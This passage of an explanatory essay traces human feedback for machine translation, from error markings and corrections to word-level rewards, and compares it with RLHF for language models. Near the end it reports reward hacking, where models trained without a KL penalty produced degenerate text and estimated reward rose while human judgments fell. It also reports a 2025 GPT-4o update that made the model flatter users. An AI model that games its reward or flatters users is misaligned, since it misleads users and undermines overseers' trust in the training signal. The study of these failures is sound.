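|---|---|---|
| None (before learning) | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| Corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Corrections, one fifth of the sentences | 24.1 | 57.9 |
| Markings, wrong words ignored | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| Markings, wrong words penalised | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 58.1 |
| One weight per sentence, from markings | 24.5 | 57.6 |

Markings led to the same BLEU and TER as corrections but took a fifth of the annotation time. Compared with a fifth of the corrections, which took equal effort, markings were half a point ahead. They had this advantage only once the total annotation time exceeded about five and a half hours.

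Low agreement between raters did not prevent learning here. This fits poorly with the 2018 study's argument that successful learning depends on reliable feedback. Two people can mark different words in the same bad sentence and both be right, so disagreement about markings may not be noise in the way that disagreement about star ratings is.

The last row of the table weakens the case for markings. When the researchers converted each sentence's markings into a single weight for all its words, the score hardly changed, so knowing which words were wrong added little. With positive weights, this training is also close to training on the system's own output without feedback, which the paper doesn't test separately.

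This study, unlike the 2018 one, included a human evaluation, in which three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each new system with those of the original. They preferred the system trained on markings in 43% of cases and the original in 36%. For the system trained on corrections, the figures were 49% and 35%. Corrections may therefore be more useful than the automatic scores suggest, though the sample is small.

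Markings can also help a large language model without further training. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), a pilot study, found that a model asked to correct its own translations treated them as correct. With human markings in the prompt, it made twice as many edits to the marked words, and nearly 70% of these edits were right.

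### Choosing the feedback by its cost

Since each kind of feedback has a different price, a system could decide for each sentence which kind to request. Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, trained a second network, the regulator, to make this decision. It could ask for a correction, ask for markings of the correct words, let the system train on its own output, or skip the sentence. The regulator learned by policy gradient, with the reward

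(gain in BLEU on held-out text) / (cost + 1)

A program used reference translations to simulate the feedback. Effort was counted as one unit for each character edited in a correction, one unit for each marked word, and zero for training on the system's own output.

Asking for corrections every time gained 0.6 BLEU points on TED talks and took 417,000 character edits. The regulated systems gained 0.4 to 0.5 points with as little as a twenty-third of that effort. On a collection of literary books, a regulator trained on TED talks did better than using any single kind of feedback. It also beat active learning, a standard method that requests corrections only for the sentences where the system's predictions are least certain.

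The regulator did not learn to identify which sentences needed help. It behaved much like a simple rule that ignores the sentence and picks the kind of feedback with the best average reward three quarters of the time and another kind otherwise. Most often it chose to train the system on its own output, regardless of quality. For example, the system translated a German sentence meaning "She reaches into her purse and hands him a 20" as "It attacks their wallets and gives him a twist", and the regulator selected that output for training.

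The savings also depend on how Kreutzer and Riezler counted effort. They ignored the time a person spends reading a sentence before marking anything. In the later study with real people, correcting took twenty times as many actions as marking but only five times as long, so counting actions overstates the effort of correcting relative to marking by a factor of about four. Their count also excludes the held-out references that the method needed to measure the gain after every batch of sentences.

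### Error spans as word-level rewards

Later work used much larger collections of word-level feedback. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained systems on about 59,000 translations in which professionals had marked the errors and their severity for the WMT competitions. For a marked error to which the system gives probability p, the loss is

−|w| log(1 − p)

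where |w| is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. The loss falls as the error becomes less likely. The system learns in the ordinary way from the words before the first error and ignores the correct words after it, because they continue a sentence that it should no longer produce.

For English to German, training on translations with their errors marked lowered the score on MetricX, an automatic measure where lower is better, from 4.20 to 2.94. Training on the same translations without the markings lowered it to 3.57, and turning the markings into preferences between whole translations lowered it to 3.79, so the location of the errors was clearly useful here. For Chinese to English, preferences did as well on MetricX (4.07 against 4.09) but much worse on COMET. MetricX had been trained on these annotations, which might have favoured the method,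 but COMET had not, and the method scored best on COMET for both language pairs.

A model can also mark the errors. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) rewarded every word a system produced using xCOMET, a network that predicts errors and their severity. A correct word received 8 points, and words in minor, major and critical errors received 4, 2 and 1. Such predictions can be poor. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model mark errors, the overlap between its markings and those of professionals (the F1 score) was only 19 out of 100.

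Word-level rewards raised most automatic scores, but human judges saw a benefit in only one of two tests. In the first, two professional translators rated translations of 200 fairly short English-German examples out of 100. Their average ratings were 66.9 and 56.1 for the system trained with word-level rewards, and 66.8 and 57.6 for the system trained with one xCOMET score per translation. In the second test, which included much longer texts, the system trained with word-level rewards scored 2.3 points higher. Ramos and colleagues found the clearest gains on the longest texts, where one score for the whole translation gives the least information about each word.

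## What reward learning for language models shares with this work

OpenAI and other companies used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn language models, which predict the next word of a text, into assistants that follow instructions. People judge a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and the model learns to produce outputs that this network scores highly. The Heidelberg group had used the same process for translation by May 2018, sixteen months before OpenAI published its first experiments of this kind with language models. OpenAI's papers cite the translation work but credit their main components to other research. The Heidelberg group had itself borrowed a loss function from an earlier paper by some of the same OpenAI researchers.

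### The two pipelines step by step

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* has a counterpart for every stage of the later method for language models. The table compares it with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

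| Stage | Translation, 2018 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Network trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs | GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, tuned on answers written by people |
| Human judgments | 16 students rated 800 translations and 14 compared them in pairs | About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts |
| Reward estimator | Small network trained on ratings or on preferences | Language model with 6 billion parameters, trained on preferences |
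| Learning algorithm | REINFORCE, minus a running average reward | PPO, with a critic |
| Restraint | Low sampling temperature | Penalty for moving away from the starting model |
| Test | Automatic scores | Human choices between outputs |

Reward learning for language models and this work both use the Bradley-Terry loss for preferences. Ouyang and colleagues write it as −log σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)), where y₁ is the preferred answer to prompt x and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a contractor who has read the prompt once supplies many comparisons.

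This loss doesn't put the rewards for different prompts on a common scale, which was a disadvantage for the preference-based estimator in the 2018 test. In theory this should not harm the training of the translation system, because a constant added to every reward for one sentence cancels out of the average update. However, it does add noise that differs from sentence to sentence. A critic that predicts the reward for each prompt can remove this noise, but subtracting one running average for all sentences can't. This may partly explain why preferences worked less well than ratings in 2018 but well enough for OpenAI later.

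Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy gradient method that John Schulman and co-authors published in 2017. It limits how far one round of updates can change the policy's probabilities, so the learner can reuse samples several times. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used PPO with four passes over each batch. Its critic was a separate network initialized from the reward estimator. Nguyen and colleagues had similarly trained their critic on scored translations before the bandit phase.

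### Staying close to familiar outputs

A reward estimator is only trustworthy for outputs like those it learned from. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler therefore drew translations at a low temperature of 0.5. OpenAI's researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − β log [p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)]

Here p₀ is the model before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the first of OpenAI's papers on the subject, also give the policy that maximises this reward on average. It is proportional to

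p₀(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β)

The earlier example with three candidate translations shows how this works. The system gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. Suppose there is also a garbled translation, D, that the system would produce once in a million attempts, and that the estimator mistakenly gives it the top reward of 1. The best policy according to the formula is then:

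| Penalty β | A | B | C | D (garbled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.000003 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00006 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.92 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A moderate penalty lets the system move from A to B, which it already produced fairly often, and keeps it away from D. With a weak penalty, the estimator's mistake leads the system to D.

Low temperature protects the system differently, by making it less likely to draw D. If it applied to whole translations, a temperature of 0.5 would square the probabilities before normalising them, and D would turn up about twice in a trillion draws. A system that never draws D can't learn to prefer it. But low temperature doesn't pull the system back if its own probabilities drift over many updates, whereas the KL penalty grows with the distance from the starting point.

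Ziegler and colleagues used both the penalty and a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, which they built into the starting model. When they left out the penalty, a model rewarded for cheerful prose wrote strings of disconnected words, such as "instantly easily easily easily".

Stiennon and colleagues tested the penalty more systematically by training summarization systems with different values of β and having people judge the summaries. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty became weaker, the estimated reward kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell, until the estimator's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The eBay learner had failed in a similar way, raising its estimated reward while its translations got worse, but its estimator had been nearly uninformative from the start.

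### Scale, fresh judgments and human evaluation

If every student completed the whole task, the 2018 study collected 16,000 ratings and 7,000 comparisons, all of the same 800 translations. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used much larger models but collected less than three times as many judgments, with 64,832 comparisons. They usually asked only one person about each pair, so their estimator was trained on far more different outputs, with a noisier judgment of each.

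Simulations indicate how much the number of different outputs matters. In the 2018 study, an estimator trained on simulated ratings of 800 translations achieved only about a fifth of the gain from unlimited true rewards. Ziegler and colleagues ran a similar test with a program that scored how positive a text was. An estimator trained on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices worked almost as well as using the program's scores directly. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but 800 outputs were probably too few.

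OpenAI's estimators had also learned much more about language before they were trained on any judgments. The 2018 estimator was a small network, while OpenAI started each estimator from a language model and replaced only the final layer. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, doubling the model's size raised the estimator's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by 1.1.

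Tests with altered texts show the difference. When Kreutzer shuffled the words of a translation, the score from the estimator trained on eBay's stars barely changed. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger estimator scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the estimator scored the improved version higher in 63% of cases, while human judges preferred it in 76%.

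The 2018 study used a fixed log, but in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human judgments of the model's latest outputs during training and retrained the estimator 19 times in a run. This keeps the estimator accurate as the outputs change. For summaries of Reddit posts, judges preferred the resulting system to one trained on an equal number of judgments collected in advance, by 64% to 36% (the paper's introduction gives 71%). For continuing stories in a given style, collecting judgments during training made no difference.

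But the arrangement was hard to run. A bug in any part stopped everything, and the estimator had often learned from a careless worker's answers before the researchers identified that worker. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting judgments in large batches, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved outputs of models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI thus ended up fairly close to the offline approach that translation researchers had adopted for eBay. Both groups chose it partly because stored feedback can be checked before a system learns from it.

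The clearest advance in the later work was human evaluation. Kreutzer wrote in her thesis that humans should ideally also judge each system trained on human rewards, but that this was infeasible with many systems to tune and compare. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to choose between a system's summary and one written by the person who posted the original text on Reddit. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43% of the time. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of cases.

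Human evaluation can also mislead, as the 2019 experiments showed. Judges preferred the system's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, although the system was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. A program that only output the source's first three sentences beat the system 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were judging accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary copied the source. The people who tested the system came from the same workforce as those who had trained it, so they rewarded the same shortcut in both training and testing.

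Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from general human preferences made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including one of French-English translation. They greatly reduced the losses by mixing in ordinary training on text like GPT-3's original training data. Translation systems adapted to news or TED talks had similarly lost some of their ability to translate parliamentary debates.

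### What the papers say about influence

All three OpenAI papers cite translation research. Ziegler and colleagues mention the 2018 rating study as an example of using human evaluations as rewards, and they also mention Nguyen and colleagues' models of imperfect raters. Stiennon and colleagues list the eBay study among earlier uses of human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF for language models was "in turn influenced by" work with human feedback in other areas, including translation research and Lawrence and Riezler's study of database queries.

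This is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers knew the work. Some of them co-wrote both the 2020 and the 2022 paper, so they were in a position to judge what had influenced them. But they don't name any technique they took from translation. Both papers also list Bahdanau's actor-critic system as an example of human feedback for translation, although it learned from automatic scores. The passages read more like surveys of a field than accounts of specific influences.

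The papers credit other research for the techniques whose origins they give. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose between outputs, following a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and co-authors. That paper used the method to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and three of its authors also worked on Ziegler's 2019 paper. The KL penalty came from work by Natasha Jaques and co-authors on generating music and dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward estimator to research on ranking search results, some of which had used clicks.

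Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, in turn, state that they followed Christiano and co-authors in fitting the Bradley-Terry model to preferences, but they considered their own setting different because they collected all the judgments before training began. Both groups had predecessors, including TAMER, a 2009 system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone that Kreutzer describes. It learned a reward function from people who watched it play Tetris and gave it positive or negative feedback.

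The translation researchers therefore have a strong claim to having applied the full loop to text early on. They were not the first to think of learning a reward function from people, and nothing in the documents suggests that RLHF would have developed very differently without them.

### The dispute about reliability

In their 2020 review of learning from logs, Kreutzer and colleagues criticised preference research, including the work of Christiano, Ziegler and Stiennon, for promoting comparisons as the better form of feedback when "the reliability of the signal has not been evaluated". Kreutzer's thesis explains that if nobody knows how consistent the judgments are, it is unclear what the reward function represents, and some other reward, or no human feedback at all, might have worked as well.

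The criticism is wrong about the two OpenAI papers, because both report how often people agreed. Their percentages are hard to compare because some labelers chose between four outputs and others between two, but the kappa formula from the eBay study roughly corrects for chance. The table also includes the figure that Ouyang and colleagues later reported for InstructGPT, with chance agreement assumed to be 50%.

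| Who judged what | Agreement | By chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers, most cheerful of four texts (2019) | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Labelers, best of four summaries (2019) | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Researchers, best of four summaries (2019) | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Labelers, better of two summaries (2020) | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Contractors, InstructGPT answers (2022) | 73% | 50% | 0.45 |

By this rough measure, the 2019 labelers were about as inconsistent as the Heidelberg students, whose comparisons had an alpha of 0.24. The 2020 and 2022 labelers were more consistent. Between the 2019 and 2020 papers, OpenAI began training its labelers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback.

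A narrower version of the criticism is better supported. The OpenAI figures measure agreement between people, not whether one person would make the same choice twice. The papers also give no numbers to support choosing comparisons over ratings. Ziegler and colleagues describe several problems with ratings and mention that comparisons were almost as useful in simulations, but don't report how consistent the ratings were.

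But the review overstates the evidence for its own position. It says the 2018 study disproved the belief that comparing is easier than rating. The students in that study found comparing slightly easier, and the two kinds of judgment were about equally reliable until the researchers removed inconsistent raters.

Both groups found that removing less reliable judgments did little or nothing to improve their estimators. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding workers with low agreement didn't make their estimator more accurate, and that it was better to keep even low-confidence judgments. In the 2018 study, keeping only the most consistent students improved the rating-based estimator slightly (its rank correlation with TER went from −0.22 to −0.23) and made the preference-based one slightly worse. An estimator that learns from many judgments averages out much of the random disagreement among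 them.

Reward learning can't average out a mistake that the labelers share. On Reddit summaries in 2019, labelers agreed with one another 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time, while two researchers agreed 61% of the time. The samples were small, but one would expect this pattern if the labelers had a habit that the researchers did not, such as favouring copied sentences. In that case, greater consistency among the labelers would have made the system copy more reliably.

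### The return of REINFORCE

The first bandit papers treated a whole translation as a single action with a single reward. PPO as OpenAI used it treats each word or piece of a word as a separate action, and a critic predicts the final reward at every step. Yet Ouyang and colleagues call their setting a "bandit environment" because the model receives a prompt, gives one answer and gets a reward, and then the episode ends.

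REINFORCE gives the same update whether each word or the whole text is treated as an action, because multiplying each word's gradient by the final reward gives the same total as multiplying the whole text's gradient by it. A critic changes the update by giving each word its own baseline. It also takes a lot of computation, since Stiennon and colleagues' critic was as large as the model it helped to train.

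*Back to Basics* (2024) proposed a return to REINFORCE-style methods for learning from human feedback. It cites Williams's original 1992 paper and a study of reinforcement learning for neural translation. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites *Back to Basics* along with newer variants, including Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (2025).

One of these methods, REINFORCE leave-one-out, replaces the critic with an average of rewards. The system draws several outputs for the same prompt and subtracts from each output's reward the average reward of the others. Suppose it draws A twice, B once and C once in the example, with rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. The baseline for B is the average of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, or 0.27, so B gets an advantage of 0.43. Each A gets −0.23 and C gets 0.03. The baseline adjusts to the difficulty of the prompt, and it adds no bias because the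 other draws are independent of the one it applies to.

The 2018 translation system already drew five translations of every sentence, so it could have used this baseline without generating more. Instead, it subtracted a running average over all sentences. Nobody had tried the per-sentence baseline on the students' ratings, so how much it would have helped is unknown.

The algorithm has come back into use, but outside the original bandit setting. Leave-one-out needs scores for several outputs from the same prompt. A reward estimator can score any number of outputs, but a user cannot. Translation researchers now rely on this ability too. Ramos and colleagues took rewards from the quality estimator xCOMET, and *PEGRL* averages over several translations of each source. Human ratings enter this work only indirectly, through the judgments used to train such estimators.

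### Ratings, comparisons and thumbs

In an early version of its 2019 experiments, OpenAI had labelers score each text from 1 to 10, before it settled on comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Good labelers often used the scale differently from one another, so the researchers had to normalise the scores, as the Heidelberg group also did. Many scores clustered around 7 and 8, which let careless workers pass quality checks by always giving similar answers. The scores also drifted during training, because labelers got used to the better outputs and became stricter.

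The last problem could not arise in the 2018 study, because the students rated a fixed set of translations. But it is a reason to use comparisons when people judge a system that keeps improving. A labeler who has become stricter will give two summaries lower scores than before but will probably still prefer the same one.

Researchers continued to use human ratings in reward learning for language models. In 2019, Florian Böhm and co-authors trained a summarization system with an estimator that had learned from human ratings of 2,500 summaries, and people preferred its output to that of a system trained on an automatic score. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate accuracy, coverage and other qualities on a seven-point scale when they tested their systems. InstructGPT's contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7. Developers still need ratings to judge whether an output is good enough,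 because a comparison shows only which of two outputs is better.

Contractors, not users, gave these judgments. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers, and they acknowledge that a contractor might misread what the customer wanted. But using contractors let them control quality, because they could select people with a screening test and give them written instructions, neither of which was possible with eBay's shoppers.

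Chatbots have since brought back direct ratings from users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are bandit feedback in the original sense, because each one judges only the answer that the user saw. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that May that the update had added a reward based on these ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check.

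eBay's star ratings had almost no measurable connection to translation quality, so the system could learn nothing useful from them. A thumbs-up probably does show that a user liked an answer, but people can like an answer because it flatters them. More ratings would only teach a system the preference for flattery more precisely.
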